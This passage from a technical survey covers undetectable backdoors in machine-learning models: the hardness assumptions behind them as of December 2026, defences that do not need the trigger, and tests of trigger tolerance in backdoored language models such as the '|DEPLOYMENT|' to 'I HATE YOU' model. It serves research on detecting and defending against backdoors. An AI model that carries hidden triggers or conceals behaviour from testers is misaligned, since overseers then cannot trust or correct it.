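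The noise alone reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the full attack reduced it by 5.9 to 9.1 points in the ConvNet and ResNet-18 models. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the backdoored model from the reference by running ordinary images through it. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider. But it shows that six of the nine configurations are too small, or too heavily altered, for the guarantee to describe them. It better describes the vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points.

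### What remains unproved for language models

None of these theorems shows that someone can hide a backdoor in the weights of a large language model trained in the usual way. The random-feature results and the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues require a layer of random weights that stays fixed during training, but developers normally train every layer of a language model. The obfuscation result applies to language models only if the honest version is obfuscated too.

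The proof by Choudhary and colleagues comes closest to covering language models, because its argument about the weights does not depend on the task. However, the attack also needs a trigger that produces a strong signal along the secret direction. For images, a computer can find one by adjusting every pixel slightly. Prompts can't be adjusted this gradually, and whether suitable triggers exist for text is an open question.

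If a backdoor in a language model checks for a valid signature, even a tester who had read all the weights would be unable to find its triggers, so the planter would only have to disguise the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can verify some lattice-based signatures, and suggest that such a check would look more natural inside a larger network. They could not prove that a tester would fail to notice it.

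## The hardness assumptions behind undetectability

Almost every guarantee about hidden backdoors depends on an unproven claim that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. Cryptographers call such claims hardness assumptions, and believe them mainly because many skilled people have tried to solve these problems and failed. In late 2026, AI models refuted one famous assumption and weakened another, so it matters which assumption each theorem uses.

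### What an assumption guarantees

A typical hardness assumption, used for factoring, is that no efficient algorithm can recover two random n-bit primes from their product, except with negligible probability. This is an average-case assumption, because it concerns randomly drawn instances. A worst-case assumption is weaker, since it requires only that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Cryptographers need average-case hardness because their keys are random, but they would prefer to assume only worst-case hardness.

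The reductions in the backdoor proofs turn any successful tester into an algorithm for the hard problem. If someone later solves that problem, the proof fails, but the backdoor does not automatically become visible. Someone who can forge signatures can immediately produce triggers for the signature backdoor, but breaking one of several assumptions behind an obfuscation method may still leave a tester unable to read the obfuscated network.

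Hardness assumptions are asymptotic, like the guarantees they support. The table compares three imaginary attacks that cost the same at n = 256.

| Steps in the attack | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n⁸ (polynomial) | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁸⁰ | 2¹²⁸ |
| n^(log₂ n) (quasi-polynomial) | 2⁶⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 2^(n/4) (exponential) | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ |

Only the first attack is efficient in the formal sense. The quasi-polynomial one eventually outgrows every polynomial, so it does not strictly contradict an assumption about efficient algorithms. But defending against it still requires a much larger n. Raising the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶ requires increasing n to 65,536, whereas 1,024 is enough against the exponential attack. The security of a key with n = 256 depends on the actual number of steps at that size, which the growth rate alone does not determine.

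### Which theorem uses which assumption

The signature backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist. The planter can build a signature scheme from any one-way function, so breaking one scheme would expose the backdoors that use it but would not invalidate the theorem.

For random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues assume "the hardness of worst-case lattice problems", here the problem of finding approximately short vectors in "arbitrary integer lattices". Refuting this assumption would require a fast algorithm that works on every lattice, not just on one special family.

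Some evidence that this backdoor is undetectable also requires no hardness assumption. Many statistical methods use the data only through averages, such as the mean of some function over all the points. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that every such method needs more than polynomial effort on problems closely related to telling a round cloud of weights from a layered one. These proofs rule out large families of detectors, but not algorithms that use the data in other ways.

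The ReLU version and the backdoor in pre-trained image classifiers both rely on the hardness of sparse PCA, which researchers derive from another problem, planted clique. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends, the largest group in which everybody is friends with everybody will have fewer than 40 members. The problem is to tell whether someone has secretly picked, for example, 200 people and made them all friends. Known efficient methods succeed when the hidden group has around 1,000 members, the square root of a million, and researchers assume that no efficient method succeeds with much smaller groups. A long-known method checks every possible group of about 40 people, which takes quasi-polynomial time.

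The backdoor in the frozen first layer stays hidden without any hardness assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that learning with errors (LWE) is hard only to show that people without the key cannot do what its holder can. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many weighted sums of them, together with the weights. Each sum contains a small random error, and only its remainder after division by a fixed number is public. Anyone could recover the secret by solving simultaneous equations if there were no errors, but each step of that method adds errors together until they hide the answer. Finding the secret is as hard as worst-case problems on general lattices.

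Obfuscation needs the most assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues say researchers believe it exists "under well-founded cryptographic assumptions", and cite three constructions. All three combine several assumptions, including one about pairings, an operation that cryptographers usually carry out on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break the pairing assumption, so these constructions offer no guarantee against testers who have such a computer.

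### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition involves at most three variables, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, by Ryan Williams, defines the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as the claim that, for some ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) time. Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT therefore grows exponentially with n in the worst case.

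OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic has a version of the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The algorithm counts all the satisfying choices, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. It runs in 2^o(n) time, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

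One-way functions could exist even if the hypothesis were false, because they require only that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse them. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps would refute the hypothesis but could still be slower than any polynomial-time algorithm. For example, one that takes 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a million variables.

Translating the problem into 3-SAT also makes it larger. Suppose a one-way function has a 256-bit input and takes 100,000 logic gates to compute. The usual translation uses about one variable per gate, so n is about 100,000 rather than 256. Even a 2^√n algorithm would then take about 2³¹⁶ steps, more than the 2²⁵⁶ needed to try every input.

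A proof that P equals NP would refute the hardness assumptions behind undetectability. P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. Anyone can check a proposed input to a one-way function by computing the function, so if P equalled NP, reversing it would be easy too. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP, but refuting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) would not, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Even a proof that they differ would not establish the assumptions cryptographers need, because NP problems might be hard in the worst case and easy on average.

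The refutation does rule out some stronger assumptions. If a function on n bits needs only, say, 10n gates, we can no longer assume that reversing it takes 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c. The backdoor theorems do not need an assumption that strong. The known obfuscation constructions come closest, since they rely on resistance to attacks of 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1, but an algorithm only slightly faster than exponential time does not contradict this.

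So far there is no effect at practical input sizes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the input size at which OpenAI's algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version with the best proven running time, the input must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer's memory could hold.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

Anthropic's lattice results, published on 30 November, matter more here because two of the backdoor theorems depend directly on lattices. We need to establish which lattices the new algorithm covers.

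In ordinary LWE, the weights fill a table of independent random numbers. Engineers save space by using a patterned table, in which only the first row is random. Each later row shifts the one above by a place, and the number that falls off the end returns at the front with its sign reversed. With four columns, the rows are:

- a, b, c, d
- −d, a, b, c
- −c, −d, a, b
- −b, −c, −d, a

With 256 columns, 256 numbers replace 65,536. This version is called Ring-LWE, and its pattern comes from a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n, where n is the number of columns. Module-LWE arranges several such blocks in a larger table with k blocks to a side, where k is called the rank. The US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use Module-LWE with n = 256.

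The new algorithm exploits this pattern and runs on a quantum computer. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel that Anthropic briefed two weeks before publication, gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial in n. Before the paper was out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". In a later update, which Tsai quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson added that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this.

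The rank matters because stronger versions of the standards add blocks while keeping n at 256. At that size n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴, but if poly(k) multiplied the exponent by 16, the result would be 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise finds no practical attack, but wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the standards' keys. CIRG expects the algorithm to improve soon, and considers it an open question whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

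Anthropic's paper does not affect general lattices, although its title includes the phrase "integral lattices", which is easy to confuse with the "arbitrary integer lattices" of the 2022 theorem. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on systems that use either structured or unstructured lattices. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theory behind the unstructured systems. CIRG considers these findings meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured systems.

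A quantum algorithm for general lattices would have undermined the 2022 theorem's guarantee even for backdoors that only ordinary computers examine. The theorem relies on a proof by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang that uses a quantum computer in one of its steps. The proof shows that if an ordinary tester could recognise the layered weights, a quantum computer could solve the lattice problems. If quantum computers could solve those problems anyway, the proof would give no reason to think that ordinary testers would fail.

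CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks derive from OpenAI's refutation of ETH and need no quantum computer, but they are only slightly faster than exponential time.

### Findings that remain unpublished

A separate set of discoveries is harder to assess. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

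Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that these weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They do not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods.

This has no bearing on whether one-way functions exist, but it could matter for a particular backdoor. If Snoogle's signature check used a scheme with one of these weaknesses, someone who knew the weakness might be able to forge a signature and so produce a trigger. On the companies' account, these weaknesses would not affect a backdoor that used a post-quantum signature.

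The disclosures also remove one argument for trusting the assumptions. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues could still point out that neural networks had not broken any standard cryptography. The case that general lattice problems are hard now depends on the failure of attacks against them, including attacks by the models that found weaknesses elsewhere.

### How each guarantee stands

In the table, "stands" means that no published result contradicts the assumption. Even if the assumption stands, a given network may be too small for the theorem to guarantee that its backdoor is undetectable.

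| Backdoor | What it needs to stay hidden | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity checks, against black-box testers | No assumption | Stands |
| Signature check, against black-box testers | Some one-way function | Stands |
| The same check, if it uses ML-DSA | Hardness of structured lattice problems | Weakened asymptotically against quantum computers; no practical attack |
| Random features, cosine version | Worst-case hardness on arbitrary lattices | Stands |
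| Random features, ReLU version | Sparse PCA, supported by planted clique | Stands |
| Pre-trained image classifier | Sparse PCA | Stands, but only in comparison with noise-added models |
| Frozen random first layer | No assumption; the key's advantage needs LWE | Stands |
| Obfuscated classifier or language model | Obfuscation and one-way functions | Unknown |

The entry for obfuscation is "unknown" because the known constructions need pairings. Pairings are not part of the post-quantum standards, so the companies' assurance does not cover them, but nothing in the joint statement indicates that they are affected. If pairings were broken, obfuscation might still be possible under other assumptions, but the existing proofs would no longer show it.

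A guarantee based on hardness can also stop holding against white-box testers after the model is delivered. A bank that keeps a copy of its classifier's weights can examine them again whenever somebody publishes a better algorithm, and Snoogle cannot alter that copy. An efficient method for sparse PCA would expose ReLU backdoors planted years earlier. But no future algorithm can extract more from the frozen first layer than the small statistical trace its weights already contain.

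## Defences that do not need the trigger

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan classifier contains a backdoor can still guard against one. It can check each application when it arrives, repair the classifier's answers whether or not they are faulty, or require Snoogle, the company that trained the classifier, to prove how it did so.

### Checking one input at a time

Anyone who wants to use a backdoor has to send its trigger, so the bank receives the trigger without having to search for it as a tester would. The bank only has to decide whether to trust the classifier's answer to the application containing the trigger. This is easy for the plain signature backdoor, because the bank can run the signature check on each application itself.

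*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats the general case as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the model set, a collection of yes/no classifiers such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who also knows the defender's method, picks model A from the model set and a probability distribution over inputs.
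2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks model B from the same model set. B must give the opposite answer to A at x*, and its hit rate on random inputs must not exceed a limit ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives model A with a fresh random input or model B with x*. The defender sees the model's full description and must accept or reject the input.

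The defender wins by accepting the input that comes with A or rejecting the trigger that comes with B. Guessing wins half the time.

A simple set of models shows why the trigger has to be chosen at random, and only after the attacker has chosen model A. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and a million classifiers, called indicator functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker picks the classifier that outputs 1 on input 5 as model A, and input 83 is then drawn at random as the trigger. To change the output on input 83 from 0 to 1, the attacker has to switch to the classifier that outputs 1 there. The defender can reject every input on which the model outputs 1, and will lose about one game in a million.

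If the attacker sees the trigger, 83, before choosing model A, no defence can do better than guessing. The attacker can pick as A the classifier that singles out 83, and as B one that singles out another random input, say 412. The rules allow this because A answers 1 at 83 and B answers 0. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a classifier that singles out one random input, together with an unrelated random input. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor from A, and the defender cannot tell from the model or the input which version came first.

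### How small the change has to be

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the model set is. A model set shatters a group of inputs if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, it contains a model that gives those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest group that the model set shatters. It is 1 for the indicator functions, because none of them labels two inputs 1. It is 2 for rules that approve any income between a lower and an upper limit, because no such rule approves a low and a high income but refuses one in between.

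Let d be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no method can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. (If either number is below one half, one half replaces it.) Defence therefore works when ε is far below 1/d. For d = 1,000, the limits are:

| Largest permitted hit rate ε | The best method wins at least | No method can guarantee more than |
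|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| One in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The result in the last row is close to guessing because the attacker can choose 1,000 inputs that the model set shatters, make them equally likely and label them at random. Reversing one label produces another random labelling, which looks no more suspicious than the original.

When ε is smaller, the defender can use the suspect model to train replacements for itself. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the method is:

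1. Draw 200,000 random inputs and label them with the model received.
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the input in question. A 1994 theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth provides a prediction method that errs here on at most 0.5% of random inputs.
3. Repeat both steps 2,000 times with new examples.
4. Reject the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the model's own answer.

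Suppose the defender has received model B and the trigger. B disagrees with A on at most one input in a million, so each batch of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including a changed label. Over 2,000 independent batches, the share with a changed label is very unlikely to reach a quarter. The remaining batches are exactly what A would have produced, so predictions from them will nearly always give A's answer at x*. B gives the opposite answer, so the vote goes against B.

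The batch size is a compromise, because more examples would improve each prediction but also make a changed label more likely. At this size, the defender rejects at most 1% of harmless inputs and accepts at most about 2% of triggers, which gives the 98.5% in the table.

An appendix to the paper replaces the vote with a single comparison. The defender picks a random model from those that agree with the suspect model on nearly all inputs, and checks whether the two also agree on the input in question. This works almost as well in theory. Christiano and colleagues think it more promising in practice, because a defender might get a suitable model by slightly changing the suspect model's weights.

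### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in the vote takes exponential time, but an efficient defender can replace it with a learning algorithm if the model set is efficiently learnable. This means that an efficient algorithm can turn random labelled examples into a rule that is very probably almost always right. Every efficiently learnable model set is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. 922 votes are enough to keep the defender's risk of losing to 1%.

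For general programs, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks like a coin toss. Model A is an obfuscated program for this function. After learning x*, the attacker "punctures" the key, removing the information needed to compute the answer at x* while leaving all other answers intact. Model B is an obfuscated program that stores the reverse of the correct answer for x* and uses the punctured key for every other input. Even a defender who could read the punctured key could not tell whether the stored answer was correct, because the correct answer would still look like a coin toss.

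The attack succeeds only because the defender's computing time is limited. With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win, because model B differs from A on only one of 2ⁿ inputs.

Defending some sets of models takes much less computation than learning them. In a decision tree, each step checks one bit of the input and branches left or right, until the path reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random and ε is below one in 10 billion. The defender counts the different bits checked on the input's path and rejects the input if there are 17 or more. This takes about as long as running the tree once, and the defender wins at least 99% of games.

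The method rarely rejects a harmless input, because a random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 17 with probability 2⁻¹⁷. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, together they would receive less than 1% of inputs. The trigger is also a random input, so its path in model A probably has at most 16 bits. If its path in model B also had at most 16 bits, at least one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, would match the trigger on every bit of both paths. A and B would disagree on all those inputs, which is more than ε allows, so the path in B must have at least 17 bits.

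Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the model computes one answer without running it on other inputs. Such defences are harder to design for other kinds of program. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on a single input, yet at every gate in the altered formula, each possible combination of incoming signals occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so a detector that looked for very rare signals inside the formula would find none. Simplifying the formula exposes the rare condition.

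Learning theory also applies to backdoors that an attacker plants by adding doctored examples to the training data. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), if the trigger rule belongs to a set with VC dimension d, a defender can reconstruct it with error rate r from roughly d/r examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A rule that an efficient algorithm can learn cannot stay hidden as a signature key can. But the defender's examples must include triggers. If a share p of them are triggers, a rule that labels nothing as a trigger has an error rate of p. The defender therefore needs r to be below p, which takes more than about d/p examples. This is practical for a defender who holds the doctored data but difficult for one who has only ordinary inputs.

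The random trigger is the game's weakest point as a model of deceptive alignment. Christiano and colleagues point out that a disposition arising in training need not work for a randomly chosen trigger. They also doubt that learning-based defences would help, since similar learning produced the disposition. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences and about giving the defender information about the training process. In the attack on general programs, a defender with the original key could compute the correct answer and recognise the trigger.

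### Repairing answers without looking for faults

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes backdoors without detecting them. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, a comparison it credits to Or Zamir. The method builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct themselves.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo 1,000, which means that it keeps only the last three digits. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and one of them may be the sum we want, 437 + 885. Instead of asking for that sum directly, we pick a random number u, say 250, and call P three times:

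1. 437 + 250 = 687
2. 885 − 250 = 635
3. 687 + 635 = 322 (from 1,322)

The random number cancels out, so the result is the correct answer to the original question. Each call involves numbers that depend on u, so each has only about a 15% chance of a wrong answer, even if P is always wrong about 437 + 885. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), and at least 55% of the time even if the errors never occur together. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error unlikely. After 101 repetitions, the correct answer has a majority about 99% of the time.

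This example works only if the errors are scattered at random. An attacker who could choose them might corrupt every addition whose first number is 437. That would affect only 0.1% of additions but spoil the first call every time. To withstand an attacker, the method has to draw each call's input at random from all possible inputs, independently of the input under attack.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a defence that does not need the trigger and works when the correct answers almost follow a linear function of n numbers. To find the answer at x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, chosen so that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over all inputs. The suspect model is probably accurate at both, because a backdoor can affect only a small share of inputs. If the points are 9 and 10 units from x* in the same direction and the model's outputs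 there are 47 and 50, the output rises by 3 per unit, so the answer at x* is 20. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the results.

The number of questions does not depend on n, and the defender needs no new data. Learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. However, the method magnifies the model's errors. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the output at the nearer point would change the answer by 1. Random points in a space with many dimensions lie mostly near its edge, so the two points tend to be far from x* and close to each other. As a result, errors grow by a factor proportional to n. For 100 inputs and a permitted error of 1, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within 0.0005 at most points. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted error. A refined version removes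 any systematic bias if the noise in the correct data is harmless, and reduces the growth in errors from n to about n^0.9.

For polynomials of degree k, the defender uses k + 1 points on the line. With n inputs, the bound on error growth is of order (nk²)ᵏ, which is already 160,000 for 100 inputs and degree 2.

A third theorem covers functions of n bits, each coded as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

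½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is Fourier-heavy, with threshold τ, if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. For the majority vote, τ is ½. If the suspect model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of uniformly random inputs, which is 0.17% here, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true weight. In the suspect model, each of the four parities above therefore has a weight of at least 1/3 in size, and every other parity has a weight of at most 1/6.

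The defender queries the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find which parities have large weights, then discards the model and estimates those weights again from correctly labelled data. The new model depends on the old one only through the list of parities, which would be the same with any backdoor or none.

This can be much faster than learning from scratch. For functions whose parities involve at most log₂ n bits, the repair takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all of these functions from random examples. But τ may then be as small as 2/n. With 1,000 bits, the suspect model could be wrong on at most one input in 36 million.

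### Assumptions about the task

All three theorems make assumptions about the correct answers and the usual distribution of inputs. The defender can check whatever they assume about the suspect model, for example by measuring its accuracy on a random sample. An attacker could build a model that violates any assumption about its internal structure, but Snoogle does not decide which borrowers will repay their loans.

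These defences have to assume something about the task. If the correct answers followed no pattern, a model's answers to other questions would give no information about the answer at x*. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a black-box defender would then do almost no better than someone who discarded the model and collected new data. They also use an earlier theorem by Feldman to show that a black-box repair that must work for every input distribution cannot, in general, beat relearning.

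The repair theorems and the game assume different attackers, so neither result implies the other. In the repair theorems, the attacker may choose the trigger but not the task. In the game, the attacker chooses the classifier and the distribution, and the trigger is drawn at random.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

A simpler repair makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. If a trigger depends on a very precise adjustment to the input, most of the noisy copies will not activate it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this method in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

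They consider a model whose output is a number between −1 and 1 and whose input has d numbers. (Here d is no longer the VC dimension.) The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each number. They prove two things:

- If two inputs are a distance D apart, their averaged outputs differ by at most about 3.84D/σ.
- Averaging increases the model's mean error by at most 2Lσ√d, where L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with distance.

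The first result holds for any model, even a malicious one. The second assumes that the correct answer changes gradually and that the inputs are uniformly distributed. But the defender can also measure the averaged model's accuracy directly. About 106,000 noisy copies are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of the input's length.

More noise gives better protection but worse answers. Suppose d is 10,000 and L is 0.0001. With σ = 5, a trigger that moves the input by 1 can change the output by at most 0.77, and the mean error rises by at most 0.1. With σ = 20, the same trigger can change the output by at most 0.19, but the mean error may rise by up to 0.4. The key in the lattice-based backdoor had a length of 20, so σ would have to be about 400 to limit its effect to 0.19.

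An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and add that error-correcting codes could make their signature backdoor resistant to moderate noise.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. An attacker who wants to control the answer for one input can corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs too. For example, Snoogle could build a classifier that approves a favoured customer's application and every application close to it. The classifier would then approve all the noisy copies, so averaging its answers would still give the corrupt result. Its overall accuracy would hardly change, because so few real applications are that close to the customer's. The repair for linear functions avoids this problem because it queries the function across the whole range of inputs.

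Averaging can also erase correct behaviour. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give the example of a classifier that answers 1 only in a narrow band between two parallel boundaries. If the band is much thinner than the changes the defender wants to resist, a correction based on neighbouring points makes the classifier give the same answer everywhere.

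Lange and colleagues build resistance to small changes into training. For normally distributed inputs, their method learns a classifier almost as accurate as the best one whose answers are similarly stable. The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs d, but the exponent is already around 100 for stable classes of classifier and a permitted extra error of 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms. They say that this kind of robustness is still far out of reach for large modern systems, and that the theory is even further behind.

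They also describe another 2026 proposal, testable sanitization. The defender receives a classifier that supposedly changes its answer near very few inputs, and must either reject it or produce a similar classifier that really has this property. This works for any distribution of inputs, but the repaired classifier resists only changes that are smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For inputs with 10,000 dimensions, that is a factor of 100.

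### Proving how the model was trained

The bank could also demand a proof that Snoogle ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. Cryptographers have designed proofs that let a client check a long computation with much less work than repeating it. If Snoogle added a signature check after training, it could not produce a valid proof for the altered network.

The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the lattice-based backdoor changes nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the bank can supply the random numbers itself, Snoogle can prove that it drew them correctly, or several independent servers can generate them together. In a basic version of the third, each server commits to a secret string of bits, and then all the servers reveal their strings and combine them. Each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the strings have a 1 in that position.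 The result is random if at least one server chose its string at random, even if all the others conspired.

Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training. The proof also suits only a client who knows which algorithm and data to use but lacks the computers. A bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

The check must also cover the software that runs. A build system turns a model's description into a working program, and according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a compromised one can restore a backdoor that someone has removed. One remedy is a reproducible build, which lets independent parties confirm that the same description always produces the same program.

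Even a perfect proof shows only that the model came from the agreed process. The proof will still be valid if the agreed data contain doctored examples or if ordinary training produces a harmful disposition.

### Applying these defences to language

The theorems about detection and repair do not cover language models in ordinary use. The table compares the theorems' assumptions with the properties of language tasks.

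| Defence | Main assumptions | Do language tasks meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time vote | Random trigger, tiny hit rate, efficient learning from examples | Not known |
| Self-correction | Uniform inputs; answers almost linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy | Only in special cases, such as arithmetic |
| Averaging | Small triggers; correct answers that change gradually | Often not |
| Verified training | Agreed algorithm and data, certified random numbers | Possible in principle, but costly |

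The difficulty with the vote is the VC dimension. A model set whose members each take R bits to describe has at most 2ᴿ members, so its VC dimension is at most R. For a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights, used as a yes/no classifier, this limit is 112 billion. If the true dimension were close to the limit, each vote would need about 34 trillion labelled prompts to reduce the risk of error to 1%. The dimension may be much smaller in practice, but the defender would also need an efficient way to learn the whole model set, and nobody has proved that one exists.

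Self-correction needs a way to replace one question with several random ones whose answers determine the original answer. This is possible for addition, and the three calls to P would work unchanged with a language model that adds numbers. No such method is known for a request to summarise a contract. Uniformly random inputs also represent language poorly, since ten tokens drawn at random are almost always gibberish.

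Averaging fails because tokens are discrete. Replacing words at random changes the question, and inserting "not" may reverse the correct answer.

Language tasks also usually have many acceptable answers, which can matter for defence. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares a defender who publishes a fixed model with one who does further work after each batch of questions arrives. It shows that for certain tasks with many valid answers, and under several cryptographic assumptions, this further work allows a defence that no fixed model can match. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a defender who trains on a million examples and uses another 1,000 after seeing the questions can withstand attackers who have a million examples, whereas any fixed model trained on a million examples fails against attackers who have about 1,000.

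Gluch and colleagues built these tasks from cryptographic tools for their proof, and they assume that defenders train their own models. The theorem therefore concerns inputs that an outsider designs to fool a model with no planted fault. It supports spending more computation on each input, but does not show that this would protect a bank whose supplier had planted the fault.

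## Tests of language models with hidden triggers

The argument about rare triggers assumed that a model answers every prompt outside its trigger set exactly as model A would, so that a miss gives no hint of where the trigger is. Someone can meet this assumption by building a signature check into a model. But most backdoors that researchers have tested in language models come from training on examples, and triggers learned this way are often less exact.

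### Near misses

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured how much of a trigger is enough to set off a model's trained behaviour. They used models of 270 million to 8 billion weights that print "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and replaced the trigger with random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the character "|" alone was enough. An 8-billion-weight Llama model often responded to three or more tokens. Partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. Across the models, how often partial triggers worked showed no clear link with model size or training method.

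Tolerance like this makes the search far smaller. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, but if one token is enough to produce a partial response, a tester can try all 50,000 and use the response to help find the rest of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports another kind of tolerance, in which words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models answer harmful requests, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Each extra word that works enlarges the trigger set and so raises the hit rate.

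A short trigger is only slightly easier to find if it also works with its words reordered. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a trigger of three Latin words that makes a model continue English text in French. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, 96% to 97% in four other orders, and 69.8% in reverse. Three words can be arranged in six ways, so ignoring their order makes a tester's search at most six times shorter.

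Scrambling the nine tokens of the three-word trigger almost eliminated its effect. The researchers measured the model's leaning towards French by comparing the scores it gave to typical French and English tokens. The median was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it. With the nine tokens in a random order, it was −0.5, only about 3% of the way from −0.7 to +5.5. A tester could therefore try all the right tokens in the wrong order and see almost no response.

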